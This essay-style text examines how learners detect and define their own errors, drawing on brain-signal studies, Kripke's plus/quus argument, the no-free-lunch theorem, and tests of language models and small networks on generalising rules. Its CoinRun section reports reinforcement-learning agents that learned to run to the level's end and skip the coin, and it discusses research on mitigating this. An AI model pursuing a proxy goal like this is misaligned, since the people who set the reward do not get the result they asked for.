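When people press the wrong button in a task that demands speed, scalp electrodes pick up a brief negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, over the front and centre of the head. It begins at about the time the hand starts to respond and peaks within roughly a tenth of a second, before anyone has told the person the press was wrong.

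Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that it reflects the output of a critic much like the one in the corridor. On their account, the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, learn which combinations of stimulus and response lead to bad outcomes. When such a combination occurs, a dip in the chemical dopamine carries a negative temporal-difference error to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes that helps to select actions. The region learns from this dip, which also produces the voltage.

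If this is right, the signal should come earlier as a person learns. At first, only the feedback can reveal a mistake, so the signal should come after the feedback. Once the person knows which button is correct, pressing the wrong one should itself trigger the signal, as the step back does in the corridor.

Holroyd and Coles tested this with fifteen people, who saw pictures on a screen and pressed one of two buttons for each. A second after each picture appeared, an image of a carrot or a lettuce showed whether they had gained or lost a cent. They had to work out the correct buttons by trial and error. Each block of 300 trials used six new pictures. For two of the pictures, one button always won and the other always lost. For another two, wins and losses came at random. Each of the last two always brought a win or always brought a loss, whichever button the person pressed. A 600-millisecond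 deadline kept people making hasty mistakes after they had learned the right buttons.

For the pictures with a correct button, accuracy rose from 68% in the first half of a block to 79% in the second. The signal averaged 6.4 microvolts after a wrong press and 1.5 after the feedback. For the random pictures, where no press was right or wrong, the signal was 0.4 microvolts after the press and 4.1 after the feedback. The signal also shifted towards the press within blocks. For the pictures with a correct button, the signal after the press exceeded the signal after the feedback by 2.1 microvolts over the first ten trials and by 7.8 over the last ten.

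For the random pictures, the response to feedback was larger when the feedback contradicted the result the person had got the last time they pressed the same button for the same picture (4.3 microvolts) than when it repeated that result (3.0 microvolts). People seem to have formed expectations from single results that were due to chance, as an agent with a high learning rate would.

The model's signals did not match people's for the pictures that always won or always lost. In the model, the signals after both the press and the feedback faded almost to nothing, because the picture alone predicted the outcome, but in people they persisted. Holroyd and Coles suggest that some further process kept searching for a way to win after the simpler system had stopped, though they acknowledge that the way they combined the two kinds of picture may have distorted the result.

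This is good evidence that people can turn outcomes into an internal standard, but it has two limits. Feedback followed every press, so the experiment did not test learning from rare outcomes, and it did not test new cases either. In the simulation, the critic had learned that certain pairs of picture and button were bad, but it had no values for the six new pictures in the next block, so the response to the press started each block at about zero.

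### Fast enough to detect, too late to prevent

If the brain can detect a wrong response within a tenth of a second, why does it make the response? *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks* (Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues, 2005) presents a more detailed model to answer this question.

In the simulated task, people see five letters, such as SSHSS, and respond to the middle one, with one hand for H and the other for S. One of these two targets appears on 80% of trials. Suppose it is S, and S calls for the right hand. People who expect an S get the right hand ready, and when an H appears they sometimes squeeze with that hand before they have finished identifying the letter. In the model, one part produces these responses, and a second part, the monitor, receives the letter's identity and the response at nearly the same time. The hand has already moved when the monitor registers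 the pair "H, right hand", which has a negative value.

Over 72,000 simulated trials, the monitor misclassified only 1.1% of responses, and its error signal peaked within 100 milliseconds of a mistake. But Holroyd and colleagues set the values of the correct pairs to 1 and those of the wrong pairs to −1 at the start, to represent the experimenter's instructions to participants, so the monitor did not learn its standard from outcomes. They leave open how a brain turns instructions into such values. The low error rate shows how well a critic can work once it has the right values. The evidence that people can learn those values comes from the experiment with the pictures.

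The model also reproduced a result that had surprised Holroyd and Coles, who had expected errors to be harder to detect when the surrounding letters clashed with the target. In people, the signal was largest, at 9.2 microvolts, for mistakes on common targets surrounded by the other letter, a condition in which they were right 94% of the time. It was 3.3 microvolts for mistakes on rare targets surrounded by the other letter, where they were right only 31% of the time. A critic explains this easily because a common target predicts success, so a mistake is a large drop from a good state to a bad one. The drop is smaller for a rare target, which already predicts a poor outcome.

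Holroyd and Coles applied the model to these results only after seeing them, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. People slow down after a mistake, and the 2005 model made the new prediction that they would slow down more after mistakes that produce a large signal. Holroyd and colleagues then checked the data from the same fifteen people and found this extra slowing.

### Conflict without a critic

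The rival account does not rely on learned values. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that the brain monitors for conflict in its own processing to decide when a task needs more control. In *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) applied this to mistakes. After a hasty mistake, the brain keeps processing the stimulus and soon starts to prepare the correct response while the wrong one is still active. Their model measures conflict by multiplying the activity of the two responses, so the product is high only when both are active. Conflict comes mostly before the response on correct trials and after it on error trials, at the time the error-related negativity appears.

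People continue processing after they respond. Yeung and colleagues cite experiments by Patrick Rabbitt in which people sometimes corrected a wrong press within 20 milliseconds, and corrected more of their mistakes when the stimulus stayed on screen longer. Reporting a mistake is slower and less reliable than correcting it. In one study, young adults reported 79% of their errors, after about 700 milliseconds on average.

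Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, found brain activity that may underlie such reports. They recorded from 28 people who had to hold back a button press on certain trials and report any slip with a second button, which they did for 68% of their slips. A brain signal that builds up before a decision kept building after slips that people went on to report, and it rose faster when the report came sooner. A signal from the medial frontal cortex, the broad area that contains the anterior cingulate, fed into this build-up. So people appear to judge whether their first decision was wrong partly on evidence that comes in after it. Either a critic or a conflict detector could contribute to that judgment.

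Both accounts can also explain much of the evidence on signal size. When a person makes a mistake even though a correct response was likely, the outcome falls further below the critic's prediction, which should produce a larger signal. The conflict account also predicts a larger signal, because the correct response becomes strongly active after the mistake. *Monitoring of language selection errors in switching* reports a larger signal when bilingual speakers switched from their first language to their second, the direction in which they made fewer errors, which fits both accounts. Yeung and colleagues' model also reproduced the signal sizes from the five-letter task, so those sizes don't distinguish the two accounts.

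Responses to feedback better distinguish the critic account from the conflict account. Feedback such as a lettuce on a screen can produce a negative voltage a second after the picture appeared, when no two responses are competing. The critic account explains this voltage in the same way as the one that follows a wrong press. Holroyd and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that the conflict account had not explained the feedback voltage. Yeung and colleagues restrict their theory to the voltage that follows a response. That restriction is fair if the two voltages have different causes, but otherwise it is a serious omission.

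Only one part of the shift from feedback to press, the shrinking response to feedback, specifically favours a learned prediction. Conflict can also explain the larger signal after the press, because as people learn the right button for a picture, the correct response will become more active after a slip and so increase conflict.

However, scalp recordings show another negative voltage, the N2, before correct responses to displays with clashing letters, and brain scans show activity in the anterior cingulate on such trials too. Conflict explains both findings, but Holroyd and colleagues acknowledge that the critic account does not.

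The most direct test of the conflict account went against it. *Error Negativity Does Not Reflect Conflict* sorted individual trials by how long the wrong and correct responses were active together. More overlap produced more conflict in simulations, so the account predicts a larger error signal on those trials, but the recordings showed a smaller one. The signal's duration depended instead on how long people took to correct themselves. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the signal measures conflict, but they do not show that a critic trained on rewards produces it. A later review, *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, describes the results on conflict as mixed.

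Holroyd and colleagues also noticed that the two models are more alike than they seem. If one measures conflict between the identified letter and the response, rather than between two responses, the incompatible pairs are exactly those to which the critic assigns negative values. The models still differ in timing because the critic can flag a bad pair even if the letter and the response were never active at the same time.

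Whichever account is right, the participants in the picture experiment had turned outcomes into a standard that they could apply before the next outcome arrived. Nobody told them which button went with which picture. If the conflict account is right, they detected a slip because the correct response became active too late, but they had still learned that response from gains and losses of a cent.

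### The reward stays fixed

The participants already preferred gaining a cent to losing one before the first picture appeared, wherever that preference came from. The experimenters decided which vegetable meant a loss, and they reversed the meanings for some participants. Participants learned to avoid the presses that led to carrots when carrots meant a loss, and to make those presses when carrots meant a gain.

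Likewise, the critic adjusts V until it predicts *r* well, but no step in the calculation adjusts *r*. If the exit in the corridor gives −1 instead of 1, five passes produce the same values with their signs reversed. The step back from the third state to the second now gives an error of +0.15, so the critic rates the retreat as better than expected, and its predictions are no less accurate than before. If the minus sign were a typo, the agent could not detect it through any number of passes.

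## Why past errors do not settle what counts as an error in new cases

Even if the reward has the right sign and the critic predicts it well in every situation the agent has met, the agent must still judge situations it hasn't met. Its past errors are compatible with many ways of judging them. For example, the corridor critic's straight line was nearly right in the five familiar places but badly wrong at the dead end, and more feedback from the familiar places would not have helped.

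Saul Kripke's argument about rules and the no-free-lunch theorem from learning theory both explain why past errors do not settle what counts as an error in new cases. They support different conclusions and call for different replies, although people often treat them as a single argument.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's example, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about addition. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since nobody has added more than finitely many numbers.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is quus:

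*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the answers she has given and all the corrections she has received fit quus as well as they fit addition.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates this arithmetical point from the question of what a speaker meant by "plus". The sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and full access to everything she has done or thought, but asks what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with her past usage. If there is no such fact, nothing determines which new answers would be errors by her own standard.

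She might say that she learned a general method. To add 68 and 57, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which agrees with counting for all the heaps she has ever dealt with. If she explains "count" by some further rule, the sceptic can ask the same about that rule.

She might also say that addition is simpler than quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists simplicity among the candidate facts that Kripke rejects. He argues that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but that the sceptic denies there is any fact here for them to describe.

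### What she would say and what she should say

Many philosophers reply by appealing to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if somebody did. In the same way, perhaps the woman means addition because she would answer 125 if asked. This reply suits learning agents well, since training produces a policy, which is a set of dispositions.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a learner would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers, and then everything the learner would ever say fits both. It doesn't help to ask what she would answer if she had a bigger brain and a longer life because, as Kripke points out, nobody knows what such a change would do to her, and it might drive her mad. If we add that she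 would still be carrying out her intention to add, we have assumed what the sceptic asked us to establish.

Simon Blackburn defends dispositions with the example of the glass. It would break on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though no ordinary glass will ever get there, so its fragility already extends to cases that will never occur. Paul Boghossian argues that the two cases differ, because the glass could be on that planet and still be the same sort of glass, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion now. Boghossian seems right about adding enormous numbers in a single step, but Blackburn could still say that she would reach the answer by repeating small steps that she can take now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy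 objects that using a procedure already involves following a rule, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

Kripke's other objection matters more for learning from error. A person's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We would like to say she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing another function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

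An occasional slip is less of a problem. The people in Holroyd and Coles's experiment sometimes hurried and pressed a button they had learned to avoid, and a brain signal followed. One of their dispositions conflicted with another, and they could notice the conflict. Smith has no such conflict to notice, and she forgets to carry again when she checks her sum.

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that, for a speaker who has only himself to consult, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". He took this to mean that we cannot speak of "right" in such a case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since birth and has a word, "green". If he confidently applies it to something blue, he can check this use only against his own confidence, so he will judge it correct.

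This conclusion is strongest when applying a word has no further consequences. If Crusoe has a word for berries that are safe to eat, and he applies it to some that make him ill, the illness is evidence that doesn't depend on his confidence. But he still has to treat it as a reason to withdraw the word, and he could instead decide that safe berries sometimes make people ill. Bickhard's requirement that an agent be able to detect its own errors therefore answers part of Wittgenstein's worry. An unexpected outcome can show Crusoe that something went wrong, but it doesn't determine whether he should call the berries on the next bush safe.

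### Eight rules that fit five cases

The no-free-lunch theorem does not depend on doubts about meaning. Suppose a machine has three warning lights, each on or off, giving eight possible patterns. An inspector wants to know which patterns indicate a fault. She has seen five of them, written here with 1 for on and 0 for off. The machine was fine at 000, 001, 010 and 100, and faulty at 011. She has not yet seen 101, 110 or 111.

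One rule that fits all five is that the machine is faulty when two or more lights are on. Another is that it is faulty when the last two lights are both on. These rules disagree about 101 and 110. In all, eight rules fit what she has seen, because each of the three unseen patterns could be either faulty or fine (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

If she adopts the two-or-more rule and predicts "faulty" for all three, and each of the eight rules is equally likely to be true, she can expect to get an average of 1.5 out of 3 right. All three predictions are correct under one rule, two are correct under three rules, one is correct under another three, and none is correct under the last. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct predictions over eight rules.

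Every other way of learning has the same average. For each unseen pattern, four of the eight rules make it faulty and four make it fine, so any prediction is correct under half of them. The inspector would still average 1.5 if she predicted "fine" for all three, tossed a coin, or predicted the opposite of what her evidence seemed to suggest. Better feedback about the five patterns wouldn't change this, since her verdicts on them are already free of noise.

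David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible rules with equal weight, no learner does better than any other on cases outside its training data. This holds however much experience the learner has. An agent that describes situations by twenty yes-or-no features might have learned the right verdict in all but twenty of the 1,048,576 possible situations. More than a million rules would still fit everything it knew, and averaged over those rules, it would judge ten of the remaining twenty situations correctly.

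### Nothing to find, or no way to find it

The inspector's machine is either faulty or fine at 110, whatever she expects. One of the eight rules is true, and a mechanic who opened the machine could tell her which. The theorem implies only that she can't work it out from five patterns unless she starts by favouring some rules over others. Kripke's sceptic makes the stronger claim that, even if the woman who adds knew everything about herself, there would be no fact that makes addition, rather than quus, the rule she was following.

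An inductive bias can solve the inspector's problem if it happens to suit the machine. It doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because a bias towards addition is one more disposition, and the sceptic will ask what makes it correct to follow it. An engineer who writes a reward into a program settles what counts as success for the agent in every situation the program can score, which removes Kripke's doubt. But the agent is still in the inspector's position whenever it has to act before it receives the score.

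How far Kripke's argument applies therefore depends on the agent's task. An agent that extends a standard it was given has the inspector's problem. If it has to build its standard from its own history, like the thermostat with only a log of temperatures, it also has Kripke's problem, because there is no existing standard to examine.

### A world that favours some rules

An obvious and good reply to the theorem is that the eight rules are not equally likely. If they were, every new verdict would be independent of the earlier ones, like a coin toss, and no animal could learn which berries are poisonous. Animals do learn this, so their world must be more orderly than that.

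However, the reply helps only a learner whose expectations match the kind of order the world has. Suppose the inspector assumes that only the number of lights on matters. The patterns 101 and 110 have two lights on, like 011, so she predicts that both are faulty. She can only guess about 111. If her assumption is true, she will average 2.5 correct predictions out of 3. If the machine is instead faulty whenever the last two lights are on, she will be wrong about both 101 and 110, and her average will be 0.5. The five patterns she has seen give her no reason to favour either case.

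Her assumption also limits what she can learn later. If 110 turns out to be fine, she will know that something is wrong, but none of the rules she is willing to consider fits both 011 and 110. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) describes some errors as unreachable for a learner with a fixed set of hypotheses. Thomas argues that language models have this limitation because training only selects among the functions a model's architecture can already compute. The limit clearly matters for the inspector, who considers only a few rules about the number of lights. But a large model can compute an enormous set of functions, so the argument doesn't show that the limit matters much in practice for language models.

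She might have learned her assumption from other machines. If she has inspected a hundred and only the number of lights mattered in each, it seems reasonable to expect the same of the next one. But she is then extrapolating from old machines to a new one, and her hundred cases fit many rules about which machines are alike. Earlier learning can supply a useful bias, but only if the learner already had some way of generalising from the earlier cases.

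Simplicity helps more here than it did against Kripke, because there is now a fact to find. But how simple a rule is depends on the language in which the learner states it. An engineer who builds circuits from AND and OR gates with two inputs needs one gate for the last-two rule and four for the two-or-more rule. Someone who thinks in numbers may well find the two-or-more rule simpler. Nelson Goodman's example is the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before some date and blue afterwards. We find "green" simpler, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and a matching word for the reverse would have to mention the date to explain "green". A preference for simple rules may be an excellent bias in our world, but it is still a bias, and it includes the choice of language.

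### Settling on the right rule eventually

A learner could also aim to be right in the end, without expecting to be right after any particular number of examples. A learner identifies a rule in the limit if, given an endless supply of examples, it eventually settles on the right rule and never abandons it. E. Mark Gold introduced this idea in the 1960s to study how anyone could learn a language.

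Suppose a teacher presents sums in order of size and marks every answer. The teacher's rule is either addition or one of the quus-like rules, each of which agrees with addition up to some number and gives 5 from there on. A pupil can guess addition until an answer based on it is marked wrong, and then switch to the quus-like rule that starts giving 5 at that number. She will end up with the right rule, whichever one the teacher has in mind, and will change her mind at most once.

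A second pupil always guesses that the rule changes just beyond the largest number she has seen. Her guess always fits the evidence so far, as the first pupil's does. But if the teacher is using addition, this pupil will revise her guess forever and never arrive at addition. The two pupils see the same examples and differ only in which rules they try first, so success in the limit depends on an inductive bias too.

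The first pupil also can never tell whether she has found the right rule. After a million sums, the rule might still change at the next one. If it changes at a number she won't reach in her lifetime, she will hold the wrong rule until she dies. A guarantee that she will eventually find the right rule is of little use to an agent that has to act tomorrow, unless something limits how long that takes.

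In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) reject learning in the limit as an answer to Kripke. Their example is a learner that assumes a universal claim is true until it finds a counterexample. This works only if the words in the claim keep the same meaning as the learner considers ever larger collections of things, which is what the sceptic disputes. Their objection seems right. Learning in the limit offers a weak kind of success to a learner whose teacher already has a definite rule, so it addresses the inspector's problem rather than Kripke's.

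### Other people as the standard

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to accept that no fact about an individual determines what she means. We can still be justified in saying that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours in enough cases. In Kripke's example, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer recites the numerals up to five, handing over an apple with each. If the grocer and the customer use these words in the same way, they are entitled to say that they mean the same by them, without a deeper fact to back this up. On this view, it is simply a fact about human beings that we agree as much as we do.

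When Jones answers 5 and everyone else answers 125, their agreement allows what seems right to Jones to differ from what counts as right. A solitary speaker such as Crusoe has nobody to disagree with him, and Kripke concludes that the idea of a rule guiding him has no real content.

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reply that following a rule is a practice, which requires many occasions but not many people. Crusoe could have a regular technique for using his marks and words, and it would show in what he does. Blackburn objects that the community is no better off than the individual. A community's dispositions are also finite, so everything its members will ever say fits some quus-like rule. And if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right, the same is true of the whole community, although Crusoe can at least disagree with the marks he made last year.

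Blackburn's objection is strong against the idea that a community creates a fact about how to extend a rule correctly to every new case, but weaker against the modest claim that other people can reveal errors an individual would miss. Smith's neighbours can tell her that she forgets to carry, even if nobody can say what makes their own rule addition rather than a rule like quus.

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) tries to explain how other people could make a difference. He imagines creatures like us that don't yet follow rules and asks what would lead them to start.

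The creatures would start out like trained animals. A pigeon that has earned food by pecking at triangular doors will peck at new triangular doors of other colours and sizes. It responds to triangles, but Pettit argues that it can't attend to triangularity as such or try to get it right. The next step is joint action, such as hunting a certain sort of animal together. To do this, the creatures must be able to think about that sort of animal even when none is present, and each must assume that the others have the same sort in mind. They would find it useful to have a name for that sort, say "tigroo".

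Pettit argues that a creature still can't be wrong about tigroos at this stage, because the same disposition that prompts it to call an animal a tigroo also determines whether the animal counts as one for it. If two hunters disagree, they can walk away and each keep using the word in its own way.

When a teacher and a pupil disagree about an animal, they can't just accept the disagreement, because both assume that there is one thing the pupil is supposed to be learning, so one of them must be mistaken. They look for an explanation, such as poor light or bad eyesight, and if none is obvious they ask what others say. Pettit stresses that someone who gives way to the majority does so to identify the animal correctly, not merely to fit in. In time the creatures learn which conditions lead to mistakes, and they can then discount a judgment made at dusk without asking anyone.

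The majority can also be wrong on this account. Pettit mentions a suggestion that human sensitivity to violet has increased through evolution, which would explain why the colour hardly appears in paintings before the 1860s. If so, earlier generations would all have missed the colour.

Pettit's story explains how creatures could come to treat their own responses as fallible, which the pigeon never does. It is less clear that the story answers Kripke's sceptic. Even after the creatures have all corrected one another, their responses cover only finitely many animals, and "tigroo" could still differ from our word for those animals in some case nobody will meet. Pettit relies on the creatures being sensitive to an open-ended range of cases from the start, so their teaching corrects a way of generalising they already share.

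In a footnote, he also allows an exception for a solitary learner, which might notice that its responses vary, identify what interferes with them, and try to track whatever it would respond to without interference. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely, though one of his own examples makes it seem more likely than he suggests. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato will discover the error on biting into it, with no teacher present. A creature with several senses and a memory has many chances to notice such conflicts. But it must still decide whether its eyes or its tongue misled it, and if it chooses oddly, its standard may drift away from everyone else's without any sign of this.

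### The coin at the end of the level

The inspector's problem also occurred in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right, avoiding obstacles, and gets a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it often went past the coin to the end of the level.

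"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent never received an error signal that could separate them. The program rewarded coins, so there was a fact about which goal was correct, and the theorem applies. Kripke's point applies instead to how we describe the agent. Its behaviour also fits "keep going right", and only a level that ended somewhere other than the right could show whether "reach the end" was a better description.

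The obvious fix is to include training levels where the two goals require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. Such levels may be too rare to have much effect on an agent trained to maximise its average reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, an agent that does well by this measure can't ignore the rare levels. In simple grid worlds, these methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. Both fixes depend on a reward that is already correct in the unusual levels, and on somebody including such levels in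 the training.

### Kripke's challenge as a test

Barman and colleagues turned Kripke's example into tests for ten language models. They wanted to know whether a model that gives correct answers also has a rule it can apply to new cases.

One test used 214 school mathematics problems, such as one in which a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a general formula for each problem, in this case (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply it to a new problem with the same structure, in this case about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks a day. Two models from the Qwen3 family did about equally well when asked the new problems directly, with the larger scoring 91.6% and the smaller 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger scored 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%. With much larger or more awkward numbers, these scores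 fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The larger model had written correct formulas for 191 of the problems. Using those formulas, it got 181 right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the most extreme ones.

In another test, the prompt contained a complete procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit, and the model had to write down every step. The larger Qwen3 model got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero.

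A score that falls as sums get longer does not by itself show that a model lacks the rule, since people also make more mistakes in longer sums. A 35-digit sum is as long as seven five-digit ones, so a model that gets each five-digit stretch right 90% of the time should get the whole sum right about 48% of the time. The larger Qwen3 model scored 39%, which is not far below that. The same calculation gives about 25% for Llama, so length alone does not explain its complete failure. The Qwen3 model often did not follow the procedure even when its answer was right. Of its 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps.

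Barman and colleagues say the plus and quus problem predicts collapses of this kind, but no prediction about behaviour follows from Kripke's argument. His sceptic raises the same doubt about someone who never makes a mistake, and the answers of a model that passed every one of these tests would still fit some quus-like rule that differs from addition on other sums. The results are better evidence for the claim about inductive bias, and one of the team's experiments supports this reading. They trained a small Qwen3 model on sums of up to 20 digits. It got 76% of such sums right, but none with one or two more digits. They then trained it with a scaffold that shows which digits belong in the same column but contains no instructions for adding or carrying. The model now got 92% right within its training range, 73% with one or two extra digits, and 34% with three or four. The examples were of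 the same kind in both cases, and the model generalised differently because it had a different bias.

The Qwen3 and Llama models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. The scaffold's effect depends less on model strength because it comes from comparing two versions of the same model.

### How much experience fixes a rule

In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) ask what bias would let a learner generalise from short sums to sums of any length. Their answer concerns what the learner considers when deciding what to do next.

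Suppose two learners hear a string of symbols and have to repeat it backwards. One stores each symbol with its position. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, position 41 is new to it, and nothing in its training determines what it will do there. The other moves a counter up by one for each symbol it hears. To answer, it recalls the symbol it last heard at the counter's current value, then moves the counter down by one. It uses only whether two counter values are the same, not what they are. With two possible symbols, it can be in only eight situations, depending on whether it is listening or answering, which symbol it hears and which symbol it recalls. It has met all eight once it has handled strings of two symbols.

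Ordinary column addition works in a similar way. In each column a child adds two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are at most 200 different columns. A child who has met all of them in short sums will meet nothing new in a sum with a thousand digits, if she ignores its length. She would have to consider the size of the numbers to follow quus.

He and Wu prove a result for each kind of learner. If a learner uses a quantity that keeps growing, such as a position or a count, then however long its training examples are, there is another learner that behaves identically on all of them and differently on some longer example. If a learner uses only a fixed set of comparisons, symbols and internal states, then being right on every example up to some finite length, which depends on the task, guarantees that it will be right on every example its memory can hold.

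He and Wu tested this with a small neural network attached to a memory made of cycles. The network could move the cycles but could not see their positions. In one experiment, they trained it on six tasks with examples of at most 3, 5, 10 or 20 symbols. All 72 runs learned their training examples. In 21 runs, the examples were too short to include every situation the task can produce, and none of those runs generalised the rule to longer inputs. For the reversal task, examples of at most five symbols were enough. After He and Wu gave the trained networks larger cycles, the networks reversed strings of a million symbols without a mistake.

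Every situation that can arise in binary addition already arises in examples of up to nine symbols. Yet when He and Wu trained the network on sums of up to ten symbols, it learned a quus, a rule that agreed with addition on the sums it was trained on but departed from it on longer ones, more often in the higher digits. The network had more internal states than it needed, and a learner can use spare states to fit short examples in a way that fails on longer ones. Training on sums of up to twenty symbols almost removed the problem. The networks then added two 100-digit binary numbers exactly in at least 99.2% of cases.

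So ordinary training can arrive at a rule like Kripke's. The networks made no errors during training that could have revealed it. He and Wu did find a warning sign that doesn't require longer examples. They gave some networks a count of the steps so far, then shifted the count by a fixed amount while leaving the short inputs unchanged. On a task in modular arithmetic, the shift changed between 33% and 55% of the answers, and the same networks did badly on long inputs. On reversal and two other tasks, it changed almost none, and the networks stayed accurate at 500 symbols. An agent could run this check on itself without knowing any right answers, if it had some reason to believe that the count should make no difference.

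He and Wu take their result to answer Kripke's sceptic, since a finite table of responses can settle whether someone means plus or quus, even for numbers nobody has encountered. This weakens the objection that dispositions are finite, because a disposition to handle 200 kinds of column covers sums of every length. But it doesn't show whether Smith, who never carries, ought to add that way. Her habit is also a finite table, which determines what she will do with every sum and extends just as reliably to a million digits.

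Their result also depends on the design of the learner. He and Wu built the memory themselves and trained only the network that controls it. Their design suits tasks such as addition and reversal, whose rules stay the same at every length. Other rules change with size. A post office may charge by weight up to 20 kilograms and refuse anything heavier. A clerk who had learned only from light parcels, and assumed that the same rule applied at every weight, would accept a 30-kilogram parcel without suspecting an error.

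## What is built in before learning starts

An agent can start out with an evaluation or an expectation. An evaluation marks some outcomes as good or bad for the agent, as hunger and pain do. An expectation makes some generalisations from those outcomes seem more likely than others. The clerk who accepts the 30-kilogram parcel may care a great deal about doing his job properly, but he lacks the expectation that heavy parcels might follow a different rule.

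In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water, with each lick setting off a flash of light and a click. They then gave some rats electric shocks and made others ill. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse, even though both groups had met all three cues together. Gemberling and Domjan found a similar pattern in 1982 in one-day-old rats, which had had very little time to learn it.

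Garcia also found that rats link illness to a taste even when the illness comes an hour later. A frog with the same expectation could link its discomfort to the metal pellet it had swallowed rather than to whatever it was looking at when the discomfort began.

### Limits that come with the body

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a very simple kind of built-in evaluation in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An animal stays alive only while certain quantities, such as its body temperature and blood sugar, remain within limits. Ashby called these essential variables and held that heredity fixes their limits. The animal behaves as before until one of these variables goes outside its limits, and then it keeps changing its behaviour until the variable returns.

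Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a moving magnet whose position represented an essential variable. When a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit jumped to another of 25 settings, more or less at random, which changed how the unit responded to the other three. The machine had 25^4, or 390,625, combinations of settings. It stopped switching when it reached one that kept all four magnets within their limits. If Ashby reversed one of the connections, the machine started switching again until it reached a combination that worked with the new wiring.

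The homeostat had an evaluation but almost no expectations. A breach of the limits did not show which setting was at fault, and the machine had no basis for trying one combination of settings before another. It also carried nothing over from one disturbance to the next.

William Powers proposed something similar for people and animals in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He described the nervous system as a stack of control loops, in which each loop sets the target for the one below, much as a person who wants to be comfortable sets the temperature that a thermostat maintains. Powers ended the stack with targets for the state of the body, which he thought were inherited. When the body departs from these targets, the system reorganises itself through random changes, and it changes faster when the departure is larger. This would give Argyris's double-loop thermostat the second standard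 it needed, but that standard, like the original 68-degree setting, would not be learned.

Evaluations like these carry over well to new situations because they measure the body, not its surroundings. Low blood sugar is as bad for a rat in a sewer as for a rat in a barn. But these evaluations come late. A rat looking for food can't wait for its blood sugar to rise before it decides whether the last turn was a mistake.

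### Letting selection choose the evaluation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their simulated agents lived on a grid with walls, plants to eat, trees to hide in and carnivores that hunted them. Each agent had two small neural networks, an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that scored its current situation. It inherited the weights of both, but could change only the action network's weights during its life.

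After each move, the agent compared the new score with the previous one. It became more likely to repeat the move in similar circumstances if the score had risen, and less likely if the score had fallen. No programmer specified that plants were good. An agent whose evaluation network gave high scores to the presence of carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably leave few descendants.

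Ackley and Littman compared these agents with others that could only learn, only evolve, or do neither. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation most often. Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

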